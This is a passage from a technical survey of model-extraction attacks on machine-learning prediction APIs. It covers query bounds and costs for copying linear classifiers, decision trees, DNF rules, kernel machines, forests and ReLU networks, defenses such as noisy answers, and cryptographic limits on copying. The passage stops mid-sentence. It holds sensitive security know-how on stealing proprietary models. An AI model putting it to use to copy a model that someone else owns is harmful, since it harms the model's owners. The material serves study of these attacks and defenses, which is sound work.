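If the owner accepts only natural inputs, an attacker copying a balanced classifier on well-spread data needs almost no extra labels. If one class is rare or the data have a peculiar shape, the restriction can raise the number of labels needed from order log(1/ε) to order 1/ε. The server also has to check strictly that inputs are natural. Sharma proves that the attacker's queries don't need to come from the distribution on which the copy must be accurate. Any source with sufficiently varied directions will do, as long as the server accepts its inputs and the attacker also has unlabeled inputs from the real distribution.

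### Answers that are wrong at random

Instead of turning queries away, an owner can answer some of them wrongly. The simplest version flips each label with a fixed probability r, independently every time. If r is below one half, the attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this turns an attack using q queries, with failure probability δ, into one that uses

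8/(1 − 2r)² · q·ln(q/δ)

queries and fails with probability at most 2δ. The 900-query attack on the digits classifier would then need about 110,000 queries if the server flipped 10 percent of its answers, and about 1.8 million if it flipped 40 percent, taking δ as 0.05.

Repeating every query is wasteful, because an answer that is probably right still carries some information. The full version of Chen and colleagues' two-features-at-a-time method handles noisy answers by moving probability from one half of the remaining arc to the other after each answer, instead of discarding a half. The amount it moves depends on the flip rate. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used this method against the same 64-feature digits classifier with 40 percent of the labels flipped. It came within 10^−4 of the true weight vector after 36,546 queries, which would have cost $3.65, compared with $0.09 for the 900 queries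 without noise.

The increase of about 40 times is between two different algorithms, since the 900 queries came from the ellipsoid method. The counting bound is a fairer comparison. An answer that is wrong 40 percent of the time supplies only about 0.029 bits, so an attacker who wants to succeed nearly every time needs at least about 26,600 queries for this classifier, up from 774 without noise. The attack used less than 40 percent more than that minimum. However, Chen and colleagues' method needs to know the flip rate.

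Randomly flipping answers isn't worthwhile for the owner, because it makes 40 percent of the answers to honest customers wrong but costs an attacker less than four dollars. An input filter doesn't help, because the attacker can repeat natural queries as easily as unnatural ones.

### Answers that are wrong in the same way every time

The owner can make repeating a query useless by always giving the same input the same answer, for example by deriving the flips from a secret function of the input. The attacker then needs different inputs with the same true label. These are easy to find for a homogeneous halfspace, because 1.01x and 1.02x lie on the same side of the boundary as x. If the secret function gives these inputs independent flips, a majority vote works again. The owner could prevent this by scaling every input to the same length before deciding whether to flip its label.

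Deliberate errors are harder to handle than random ones. The O(opt) + ε guarantee of Diakonikolas and colleagues covers them, even if repeating a query always returns the same answer, as long as the errors affect only a small share of Gaussian inputs. For an attacker limited to a pool of inputs, Sharma shows that majority votes still handle random flips if the flip rate is bounded below one half, but leaves deliberate errors as an open problem. The pool attack depends on rare inputs that happen to point in particular directions, so an owner could falsify the labels of just those inputs and affect few honest users.

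Another defense makes the noise depend on how close an input is to the boundary. In a scheme that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues proposed, the server learns a distribution of weight vectors that all classify the data accurately, and draws a new one for each query. Nearly every draw gives the same label to an input far from the boundary, so honest users lose little accuracy, while the labels for inputs near the boundary are close to random.

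This hurts efficient attacks, because they are efficient only when they can query near the boundary. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that, on average, the server gave wrong answers to about half the queries made by Chen and colleagues' method. For some inputs the error rate was above one half, so a majority vote over repeated queries settles on the wrong label. The attacker can't tell which inputs these are. Neither that method nor the ellipsoid method recovered the classifier.

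A much cruder attack worked despite the noise. It queries random directions, multiplies each by its label (1 or −1) and uses the direction of the sum as the copy's weight vector. This works because most random inputs are far enough from the boundary for the server to answer them reliably. However, averaging takes many queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' guarantee requires a number that grows with 1/s², where s is the copy's distance from the true weight vector. In their experiments, reaching a distance of 0.1 took at most about 10,000 queries, and reaching 0.001 took about ten million.

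At Amazon's price, those attacks would cost about $1 and $1,000. If inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a copy at distance 0.1 disagrees with the original on about 3 percent of them. Such a copy remains very cheap, so the defense mainly protects the last few percent of agreement. Rejecting unnatural inputs would add little if real inputs point in all directions about equally often, because the attacker could then average over real inputs instead.

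## How many queries do decision trees and kernel machines take?

A linear classifier changes its label at most once along any straight line, but decision trees and kernel machines can change theirs several times, which is enough to rule out a log(1/ε) rate in the worst case. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and gives the label at the leaf it reaches. A tree with three leaves can test whether x is above a and then whether it is above b, and so accept exactly the inputs in an interval. A kernel machine that scores x by (x − a)(b − x) does the same. Both classes therefore contain the narrow intervals, which took about 500 queries for an error of 0.001, so the number of queries they need in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/ε.

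Trees on yes/no features are no easier in this respect, because they include the needles. A tree that accepts one pattern of nine fields has only ten leaves, but finding the pattern can take 511 queries. An attacker can at best hope for a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε. In the early 1990s, Kushilevitz and Mansour found an algorithm that achieves this for yes/no features.

### A tree as a sum of parities

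Suppose a bank's form has 30 yes/no fields. Let Xᵢ be 1 if the answer in field i is "no" and −1 if it is "yes", and let the two labels also be 1 and −1. The bank's tree looks at field 1 first. If the answer is "no", the label is X₂, and if it is "yes", the label is X₃. One formula covers both cases:

f = ½X₂ + ½X₃ + ½X₁X₂ − ½X₁X₃.

When X₁ is 1, the two terms with X₃ cancel and leave X₂. When X₁ is −1, the terms with X₂ cancel and leave X₃.

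A product such as X₁X₂ is a parity, which equals −1 when an odd number of its fields are "yes". There are 2^30 parities on 30 fields, and every classifier on those fields can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. The weight of a parity, its *coefficient*, is the share of inputs on which the parity equals the label minus the share on which it doesn't. X₂ matches the bank's label on 75 percent of inputs, so its coefficient is 0.75 − 0.25 = ½. The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1.

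The bank's tree has four nonzero coefficients out of about a billion. Larger trees have more, but a small tree can have only a few large ones. Since each input reaches exactly one leaf, the classifier is a sum with one term per leaf: the leaf's label times a function that is 1 for inputs reaching the leaf and 0 for all others. For the leaf after two "no" answers, that function is

(1 + X₁)/2 · (1 + X₂)/2 = ¼(1 + X₁ + X₂ + X₁X₂).

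A leaf after two questions has four coefficients of size ¼, and these sizes add up to 1. A leaf after k questions has 2^k coefficients of size 2^−k, which also add up to 1. So the absolute values of all the coefficients of a tree with m leaves add up to at most m, as Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010) explain in *Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm for learning decision trees*. This means at most m/τ coefficients can have an absolute value of τ or more.

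The attacker can ignore coefficients with absolute value below τ. The square of each is at most τ times its absolute value, so these squares add up to at most τm. *Notes for Lecture 9* (Trevisan and Etesami, 2005) sets τ to ε/(2m), which limits this loss to ε/2 and leaves another ε/2 for errors in estimating the large coefficients. The copy outputs the sign of the weighted sum of the parities with large coefficients. It can be wrong about an input only if the sum differs from the label by at least 1, so its error is at most the average squared difference between the two, which is at most ε.

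### Finding the heavy parities

Testing a billion parities one at a time is infeasible, so Kushilevitz and Mansour test them in groups. A group's weight is the sum of its members' squared coefficients.

1. Start with one group that contains every parity and has weight 1.
2. Split each group into the parities that include the next field and those that don't.
3. Use queries to estimate the weight of each half, and discard any half that weighs less than about τ².
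4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every field. Each surviving group then contains a single parity.
5. Estimate the surviving coefficients from random queries.

Step 3 depends on choosing the inputs. To find the weight of the group of parities that include field 1 but not field 2, the attacker fills in fields 3 to 30 at random, then makes two forms from them by filling in fields 1 and 2 at random, separately for each form. It queries both forms and multiplies together the two labels and the two values of X₁. The average of this product over many pairs is the weight of the group. Random samples wouldn't supply these pairs, because two random forms almost never agree on 28 fields.

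On the bank's tree, the first split produces two groups of weight ½ and the second produces four of weight ¼. Each later split puts all of a group's weight in one half and none in the other. The attacker estimates 230 weights in all. The attacker can use the same pairs of forms for every group at a given stage, so about 1,170 pairs per stage are enough to tell ¼ from 0 every time with 95 percent confidence. That comes to about 70,000 queries, or $7 at Amazon's 2016 price.

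This is a lot for such a small tree. There are only about 400,000 ways to write a tree with two levels of questions on 30 fields, so the counting bound is at most 19 queries. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, mentions a more direct method for classifiers that depend on only a few fields. The attacker finds two forms with different labels, then runs a binary search over the fields where they differ, which finds a field that matters in about five queries. After finding all three fields that matter in this tree, the attacker needs eight queries to learn the label for every combination of their values. But the number of queries grows with 2^k, where k is the number of fields that matter, and a tree with 50 leaves can use all 30.

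For a tree that size, the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm needs on the order of 10^16 pairs of queries in the worst case. With 50 leaves and an error of 1 percent, τ is 0.0001, so the attacker may have to detect a weight of 10^−8 by averaging products that are each 1 or −1.

A shallow tree's nonzero coefficients can't be that small. In a tree with at most d levels of questions, every coefficient is a multiple of 2^−d, so the attacker can find the nonzero ones and recover the tree's labels exactly. *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (2019) gives a bound of order 2^(6d)·n·(log(n/δ) + d) queries for this use of the algorithm. Bshouty describes a later method that needs on the order of 2^(2d)·d²·log²n. It combines a few random inputs in every possible way, so each answer contributes to many estimates. With five levels, 30 fields and all constants set to 1, the first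 formula gives about 400 billion queries and the second about 600,000.

### Agreement on which inputs?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues restate the Kushilevitz–Mansour result as an extraction attack. For any tree with m nodes on n yes/no features, the attack uses a number of queries polynomial in n, m, 1/ε and log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, it produces a copy with error at most ε under the uniform distribution, where each feature is independently yes or no with equal probability.

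Real forms look nothing like this. A leaf seven questions deep receives less than 1 percent of coin-flip forms, so a copy with 99 percent agreement could be wrong about the whole leaf, even if most of the bank's customers end up there. If the form records a choice among ten professions as ten yes/no fields, only 10 of the 1,024 possible patterns make sense. With two such questions, about one coin-flip form in 10,000 is valid, and the copy could be wrong about all of those. (Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm also works on features with more than two values, which avoids this particular problem.)

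An attacker with a supply of real forms can get an accuracy guarantee for real data. Servedio cites algorithms that learn trees exactly in polynomial time from membership queries and counterexamples. A prediction service doesn't provide counterexamples, but the attacker can look for them by sending real forms to the server and comparing its labels with the copy's. If the copy is wrong on more than 1 percent of real forms, 300 of them will reveal a mistake with 95 percent probability. The attacker then gives each mistake to the algorithm as a counterexample. The total number of queries is still polynomial, whatever the distribution of real forms.

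Rejecting unusual inputs may not stop the attack either. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012) gives an algorithm that learns trees using queries that each change only on the order of log n fields of a randomly sampled input. These small changes are enough because few inputs reach the deep leaves, so nearly all the weight is on parities of a few fields. The proof again assumes uniform inputs.

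### Why a thief doesn't need a tree

The Kushilevitz–Mansour copy is the sign of a weighted sum of parities, and usually doesn't resemble a tree. Theorists call a learner *proper* if its output always belongs to the same class as the target, and *improper* otherwise. Proper learning can be much harder. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a tree as small as the target, unless NP-complete problems have efficient randomized algorithms. This holds even if the algorithm can use membership queries and random samples, and the tree may be wrong on some small constant fraction of inputs.

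Their proof starts with a graph and the NP-hard problem of finding a small set of vertices that touches every edge. They define a classifier for forms with one yes/no field per vertex, which accepts a form only if the fields marked "yes" are exactly the two ends of some edge. The size of the smallest decision tree for this classifier depends on the size of the smallest such set, and an enlarged version of the classifier makes the dependence strong enough for the proof. Membership queries don't help, because anyone with a list of the edges can already answer them.

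The problem stays NP-hard even when the learner is given the whole target as a tree. The difficulty is in finding a compact description, and someone who had already stolen the bank's tree would face it too. The theorem therefore doesn't protect the bank, because a thief who wants to avoid fees, or to find out which applications get through, only needs a program that gives the right labels.

A thief who wants to read the bank's rules may want a small tree. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness result to finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size. Both results apply to distributions chosen to be difficult. For uniform inputs, Koch and colleagues cite an algorithm that finds a tree of size s in time poly(n)·s^O(log log s), which is nearly polynomial.

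### Several rules at once

Some classifiers accept an input if it meets any one of several conditions, each requiring particular values in particular fields. Such a rule is a *DNF formula*, and each condition is a *term*. Any tree with s leaves is a DNF formula with at most s terms, one for each accepting leaf, but a short formula may require a very large tree. A short formula's coefficients can also add up to an exponentially large number, as Trevisan and Etesami note, so the argument for ignoring small coefficients fails.

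Jackson's Harmonic Sieve, an algorithm from the 1990s, gets around this by looking for one parity at a time. It finds a parity that predicts the label slightly better than chance, gives more weight to the inputs the copy still gets wrong, and repeats the search on the reweighted inputs. According to *Quantum DNF Learnability Revisited*, the best version needs about n·s²/ε² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 30 fields, ten terms and an error of 1 percent, that is about 30 million queries, or $3,000 at Amazon's price. The guarantee again assumes uniform inputs, and *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) notes that the technique doesn't seem to help with arbitrary distributions.

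If every condition only requires certain fields to be marked "yes", an attack that needs far fewer queries works for any distribution. Angluin's 1988 paper gives the algorithm, which builds on one of Valiant's. The attacker starts with a copy that rejects everything and sends real forms to the server until it finds one that the server accepts and the copy rejects. It then changes each "yes" on that form to "no", one at a time, and changes it back if the server stops accepting the form. The fields still marked "yes" at the end make up one condition, which the attacker adds to the copy. With ten conditions and 30 fields, finding the conditions takes at most 300 queries, and checking for forms that the copy wrongly rejects takes about 5,900, if the attacker allows an error of 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of failure.

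Another kind of combined rule accepts an input only if it passes several linear tests, as when a bank sets a minimum for each of three scores. Learning theorists call this an intersection of halfspaces. It is very hard to learn from random samples alone. Alman and Patel (2026), in *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, gave the first algorithm that does it in fewer than exponentially many steps, even for two tests. Queries make it easier, but how much easier depends on the inputs:

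- For uniform yes/no inputs, Servedio cites an algorithm that takes time (n/ε)^O(k) for k tests, and works however the classifier combines their results.
- For Gaussian inputs, *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) gives an algorithm that tolerates wrong labels. Its number of queries is polynomial in d/ε, but it also needs labeled random samples, and their number grows exponentially as ε shrinks.
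- For arbitrary distributions, Servedio cites an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of features, the number of tests and 1/ε, but also depends on how close the sampled inputs lie to the boundaries.

*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) gives a bound that holds for arbitrary distributions and doesn't depend on closeness to the boundaries. The algorithm builds many candidate regions from the sampled inputs, queries every corner of each, and outputs the first region whose corners all get label 1. Since an intersection of halfspaces is convex, the target must accept everything in that region. For s tests on d features and m samples, the bound is (2es)^d·m^(s(d²+1)) queries. With two tests, two features and 1,000 samples, this is about 10^32, so the theorem shows that the class is learnable but doesn't give a usable attack.

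The number of queries must also increase with the number of tests. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (2022) proves that, given enough features, an attacker with a budget of q queries can do little better than guess at random on some intersections of at most q^101 halfspaces.

### Kernel machines

A kernel machine, or kernel SVM, keeps some of its training inputs x₁, …, x_N and compares each new input with them. Its score is

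ŷ(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_N K(x, x_N) + b,

where the kernel K measures similarity, and the label is the sign of the score. A common choice is the RBF kernel, which decreases smoothly as the distance between the two inputs grows.

With some kernels, the score is a linear function of a longer list of features. A quadratic kernel on 20 features amounts to a linear classifier on 230: the original 20, their squares and their pairwise products. The attacker sets only the original 20 and the server computes the other 210, so an attack on linear classifiers may not work with d = 230. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that a query on the longer list may not correspond to any real input. The attacker is restricted like the one confined to the parabola of points (x, x²), but here the model itself imposes the restriction, so the owner doesn't need an input filter.

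With the RBF kernel, the longer list is infinite, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues offer an attack without a proven bound. The attacker trains a first copy on a few random queries. The attacker then repeatedly generates random inputs, queries the one whose score under the copy is closest to zero, and retrains the copy with the new label. Tramèr and colleagues' earlier method, adaptive retraining, also looks for inputs near the boundary, but it uses line search on the server, and every step uses a query. The new method searches on the attacker's own computer.

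| Dataset | Queries, adaptive retraining | Accuracy | Queries, new method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 5 to 224 times. The upper figure comes from the Adult dataset, and the improvements on the other three are between 5 and 11 times. The new copies were also less accurate on those three datasets. On Mushroom, the error rate rose from 1.5 to 5.5 percent, so part of the improvement comes from stopping with a worse copy. The attacker also knew the kernel's settings, but one who doesn't can try several and compare the results.

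### Trees and forests in practice

For trees, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a method from active learning instead of the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm. For each input in an unlabeled stream, the attacker compares its current tree with an altered version that labels the input differently. If both trees fit the answers so far about equally well, the attacker queries the input. Otherwise it queries with a probability p below 1, and counts any answer 1/p times to make up for similar inputs it skipped.

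One attack took 244,188 queries, or about $24, to copy a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset. Tramèr and colleagues' path-finding attack needed 18,323, but it requires a server that reports which leaf each input reached and accepts inputs with missing fields. On a small dataset of iris measurements, the two attacks needed 361 and 246 queries, respectively.

These experiments measured accuracy on the original task, which is a poor guide to how often the copy and the target agree. The Adult copy was right on 80.2 percent of test inputs and the target on 81.2 percent. With two labels, they could have disagreed on anywhere from 1 to 38.6 percent of inputs. On a survey about how people like their steak, the copy scored 73.1 percent and the target only 52.1 percent, so the copy was more accurate but imitated the target poorly, disagreeing with it on at least 21 percent of inputs.

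A random forest labels an input by a majority vote of many trees. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe how to adapt their method to forests by flipping the votes of just enough trees to change the forest's label, but they report no experiments on forests.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) gives an attack that provably copies trees and forests exactly, but the server must return both the label and the nearest input with a different label inside any region the attacker names. The attacker starts with the whole input space and queries its center. If the server returns an input with a different label, its position shows where the tree makes a cut, and the attacker divides the region there and continues with each part. If the server finds no such input, the whole region has one label.

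The number of queries depends on how many different cutoffs the model uses for each feature. With four features and five cutoffs on each, the attack takes at most 2,591 queries, while someone who already knew the model might need only 41 to confirm it. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that repeatedly divides the input space can guarantee a better ratio of attack queries to confirmation queries. In their experiments on single trees, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding. For forests trained on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset with five features, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes, because the trees in a large forest partly duplicate one another.

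The attacker can make an exact copy because the server reports when a region contains only one label. An attacker who sees only labels can query a region a thousand times, get the same label each time, and still miss a narrow box inside it where the label is different.

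## Are there neural networks that no efficient attacker can copy from labels?

An attacker may fail to copy a neural network because the attack needs too many queries, or because computing the copy from the answers would take too long, even if the answers determine it. If the copy only has to be approximately right, the number of queries is rarely the obstacle.

### How many labels fix an approximate copy

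The image classifier of Ito and colleagues has 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 neurons and ten outputs. Replacing the ten outputs with a single output whose sign gives the label leaves 13,393 parameters. With 32 bits per parameter, there are at most 2^428,576 possible networks.

Suppose the attacker draws m inputs at random from the real distribution, gets their labels, and outputs any network that fits them all. A network that is wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs fits all m labels with probability at most 0.99^m. The chance that any such network fits is therefore at most 2^428,576 × 0.99^m, which drops below 5 percent at about 30 million labels. Those labels would cost $3,000 at Amazon's 2016 price.

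This count depends on the 32 bits. With real-valued parameters there are infinitely many networks, but they can still label m given inputs in only a limited number of ways. Learning theorists measure this with the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which a class can give every possible combination of labels. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold gives label 1 to the lower of two inputs and 0 to the higher. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three inputs but not the middle one. If the VC dimension is V, the number of labels on random inputs needed for an error of ε is on the order of (V·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

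*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order W·L·log W. For the 13,393-parameter network, the paper's explicit formula gives a VC dimension of at most about 920,000. Using the paper's bound on the number of labelings in a standard theorem gives about 290 million random labels for 1 percent error. That is ten times the figure for 32-bit parameters, but it holds for parameters of any precision.

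The VC dimension, V, also sets a minimum number of queries for attackers who choose their queries. If real inputs are evenly spread over V inputs that the class can label in every possible way, an attacker needs about 0.86·V queries to reach an error of 1 percent, by the counting bound. Bartlett and colleagues construct ReLU networks with W parameters and L layers for which V is on the order of W·L·log(W/L), so V can exceed the number of parameters. These networks store a table of labels in the binary digits of their weights. The first layer selects the weight for one row, and later layers remove that weight's digits, several at a time, until they reach the digit for the right column.

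So the number of queries needed for an approximate copy grows only polynomially with the size of the network. But the attacker still has to find a network that fits 30 million labels, and trying all 2^428,576 networks is infeasible.

### Needle networks

Exact copying can take exponentially many queries, even if the server returns numeric outputs. Jagielski and colleagues prove this with a network version of the needle-in-a-haystack problem. They assume each feature can take p values, such as the 256 brightness levels of an 8-bit pixel. For any k up to the number of features, they describe a class of networks with 3k neurons in the first layer that takes on the order of p^k queries to copy exactly.

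The building block is a "tent" made of three neurons that look at one feature x:

T(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − b) − 2·ReLU(x − (a + b)/2).

Below a, all three terms are zero. Above b, they cancel. In between, T rises to a height of (b − a)/2 at the midpoint and falls again. The network scales k tents, one for each of k features, to a height of 1 and combines them:

f(x) = ReLU(2T₁/(b₁ − a₁) + … + 2T_k/(b_k − a_k) − (k − 1)).

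The sum exceeds k − 1 only if every tent is above zero, so f is zero outside a box that limits all k features. (The paper leaves out the factor of 2. The tents would then reach only ½, and f would be zero everywhere for k of 2 or more. With the factor restored, the theorem holds.)

If each tent covers one of the p values, there are p^k non-overlapping boxes. A query outside the hidden box returns zero and rules out at most one other box. With four pixels and 12 neurons in the first layer, the attacker may need 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) queries, which would cost about $430,000. As with the Boolean needle, a copy that always outputs zero matches the network on all but a tiny share of evenly spread inputs.

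An attacker who has made an exact copy of a network may be unable to confirm that it is exact. Jagielski and colleagues prove that testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even when both sets of weights are known. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to exactly T. One network always outputs zero. The other has three hidden neurons and outputs a nonzero value only when the numbers selected by the input add up to T, so the two networks differ only if some selection has that sum. An efficient attack that guarantees an exact copy therefore has to assume something about the network.

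### Networks that compute a secret function

Copying a classifier, even approximately, can require more computing time than any efficient attacker has. A *pseudorandom function* can provide this protection. It is a family of functions f_s, each with a secret key s. Anyone with the key can compute f_s quickly, but without it, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell f_s from a truly random function, even by querying it on inputs of its choice.

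Suppose the owner picks a random key and deploys f_s as a classifier of n-bit inputs. The following argument, which goes back to Valiant in 1984, shows that no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing:

1. Assume an attacker can make a polynomial number of queries and then predict the label of a fresh random input with a probability noticeably above one half.
2. Take a black box that holds either f_s or a truly random function. Run the attack on it, passing each query to the box.
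3. Draw a new random input and compare the attacker's prediction with the box's answer.
4. If the box holds f_s, the two match noticeably more than half the time.
5. If the box holds a random function, the label of a new input is a coin flip that has nothing to do with earlier answers, so the two match half the time. (With 128-bit inputs and a billion queries, the chance that the new input repeats an old one is about 3 in 10^30.)
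6. Repeating the test therefore tells f_s from a random function, which contradicts the definition.

The main obstacle is computation, not the number of queries. With a 128-bit key, if different keys give unrelated labels, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any wrong key matches all of 138 random labels. But trying every key at a trillion per second would take about 10^19 years.

Under this result, almost every key produces a classifier that is hard to copy, so an owner who picks a key at random can expect the resulting classifier to be protected. The lower bounds for intervals and needles give an owner less, because they show only that some member of a class is hard to copy.

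### From encryption to neural networks

To apply the argument to neural networks, theorists had to find networks that can compute suitable functions. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, began with attackers who see only random examples. Their hard classifier takes an encrypted bit as input and outputs the decrypted bit as its label. In public-key encryption anyone can encrypt bits, so the attacker can produce labeled examples without help. If those examples were enough to learn the classifier, anyone could learn to decrypt.

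The result covers constant-depth threshold circuits, networks with a fixed number of layers in which each neuron outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a cutoff and 0 otherwise. It assumes that one of three number-theoretic problems is hard: inverting RSA encryption, recognizing squares modulo a composite number, or factoring Blum integers, which are products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4.

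With membership queries, the attacker can have any message decrypted. Some encryption schemes are secure against an eavesdropper but not against this. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (Angluin and Kharitonov, 1995) therefore uses a scheme by Naor and Yung that stays secure when an attacker can request decryptions of chosen messages. Under the same three assumptions, no polynomial-time attacker with membership queries can learn to predict constant-depth threshold circuits.

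That proof relies on an unusual distribution of inputs, encrypted messages. Kharitonov's *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* removes this limitation. It shows that even when the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, using membership queries to predict labels slightly better than guessing is as hard as factoring Blum integers.

Angluin and Kharitonov also used digital signatures to show that queries may not help with DNF formulas. Suppose every real input carries a signature that only the owner can produce, and the classifier gives label 0 to any input without a valid signature. An attacker who alters a signed input gets label 0 and learns nothing. Servedio summarizes the result as saying that DNF formulas are either learnable in polynomial time without membership queries or not learnable even with them. The theorem applies to learners that must work for every distribution,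 including distributions of signed inputs, so it is consistent with Jackson's algorithm, which learns DNF formulas with queries when inputs are evenly spread. *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) uses the same theorem to show that queries also don't help with short regular expressions.

### Hiding the key from real-valued queries

All these results concern inputs made of bits, but a ReLU network accepts any real numbers. Queries with the value 31 revealed the weights of the 30-bit needle one by one. A network that is secure on bit strings might similarly leak its key when an attacker queries values other than 0 and 1, such as 0.37.

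Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, show how to prevent this, using a construction from Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*. Let f be a network that computes a pseudorandom function on bits and never outputs more than 1. The construction adds two small parts and applies both to every feature t of a real-valued input z:

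- N₁(t) rounds the feature to a bit. It is 0 below −δ, 1 above δ, and a straight ramp in between.
- N₂(t) is an alarm for the ramp. It is 1 when t is within δ of zero, falls to 0 at a distance of 2δ, and stays 0 beyond that.

The full network outputs

ReLU(f(N₁(z)) − N₂(z₁) − … − N₂(z_d)).

If any feature is on the ramp, its alarm subtracts at least 1 and the output is zero. Otherwise, N₁ has turned z into an exact bit string, and the output is f of that string, minus alarms that anyone can compute without the key. An attacker who can query f on bit strings can therefore work out the network's answer to any real-valued query, and gains nothing from being able to make such queries.

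The alarms rarely go off on natural inputs. With 1,000 features and δ = 10^−6, only about 0.16 percent of Gaussian inputs have a feature close enough to zero to trigger one. On the rest, the network computes f from the signs of the features.

Rounding and alarms add two hidden layers, so if networks with L hidden layers can compute pseudorandom functions, no efficient attacker can copy every network with L + 2 hidden layers, even from exact numeric outputs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues state this in terms of average squared error, which no efficient attacker can bring below 1/16. The construction also covers attackers who see only labels, because anyone who sees the numeric output can compute the label from it. If the label is 1 when the output exceeds ½, an efficient attacker in the 1,000-feature example can match the network's labels at most about 50.1 percent of the time.

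How deep the network must be depends on the assumption. The decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption (DDH), on which several key-exchange protocols rely, gives pseudorandom functions in threshold circuits of depth 4, which in turn give hard-to-copy networks with six hidden layers. Learning with Errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret vector from noisy weighted sums of its entries, also gives hard networks of constant depth, but the constant may be larger or smaller. Nobody has built a pseudorandom function from a widely believed assumption in threshold circuits of depth 3, and whether one exists is a longstanding open question.

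Some hardness results for neural networks need no assumptions, but they don't protect against membership queries. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues prove that *statistical-query* learners, which see only noisy averages over the data, can't efficiently learn networks with two hidden layers. One version of their proof hides a parity in the network. No statistical-query learner can efficiently learn parities, but n + 1 membership queries are enough to identify one.

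### What numeric outputs give away

Efficient attacks with guarantees exist for shallower networks, but they need numeric outputs. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proves that an attacker can approximate any ReLU network with one hidden layer to an average squared error of ε on Gaussian inputs. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the network's size, the size of its weights and 1/ε.

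The attack uses changes in slope to find a neuron's activation boundary, the surface on which it switches on or off. Along any straight line, the output of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces, and its slope changes only where the line crosses such a boundary. Suppose the output along one line is 2·ReLU(t − 0.3). Queries at t = 0 and t = 0.1 both return 0, so the slope is 0. Queries at t = 1 and t = 1.1 return 1.4 and 1.6, so the slope is 2. If the slope changes only once between the two pairs, the pieces must meet at t = 0.3, so four queries locate the boundary exactly. With more features, comparing slopes in every direction on either side of the boundary gives the neuron's weights, up to sign.

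The method has trouble when neurons almost cancel. Chen, Klivans and Meka give the example of a narrow bump made of three neurons, the same shape as the tent in a needle network. The slope is zero at both ends of the line and usually in the middle, so comparing slopes doesn't show which half contains the bump. Finding a bump of width δ takes on the order of 1/δ queries, so even numeric outputs don't allow a log(1/ε) rate for every network. Instead of using binary search, their algorithm divides the line into equal intervals and compares the slopes at the midpoints to get candidate neurons. A few representatives can replace a cluster of nearly identical neurons, and linear regression finds a combination that approximates the network.

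*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an attack that recovers a network exactly if its activation boundaries are not too close together or otherwise degenerate. The paper's "membership queries" return numbers, not labels. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of d₁ neurons, the attack takes on the order of d₁·d + d₁·log(1/δ) queries, where δ measures how far the network is from being degenerate. With 784 inputs and 16 neurons, the first term is 12,544, one query for each weight into the hidden layer.

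They also handle two hidden layers if the first is no wider than the input and the output responds to every neuron in it. The second condition usually holds if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many neurons as the first. Earlier attacks had to work out whether each neuron's weights had the right sign, sometimes by trying every combination. Daniely and Granot avoid this with the identity

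w·x + b = ReLU(w·x + b) − ReLU(−w·x − b).

A neuron with the wrong sign differs from the right one only by a linear function, so the attacker can correct for all the wrong signs by adding one linear term to the copy.

None of this works directly with labels, because they stay the same almost everywhere and so have no slopes to measure. In the example of 2·ReLU(t − 0.3), suppose the label changes when the output passes 1. A binary search finds the change at t = 0.8, but 4·ReLU(t − 0.55) also passes 1 at t = 0.8, so labels don't determine the slope or the point where the neuron switches on. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that their exact attack fails if the model returns only the class. With more features, the decision boundary bends where it crosses an activation boundary, and attacks on trained networks look for those bends.

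A small network shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a classifier checks four numbers from 0 to 255 against a secret code c by computing

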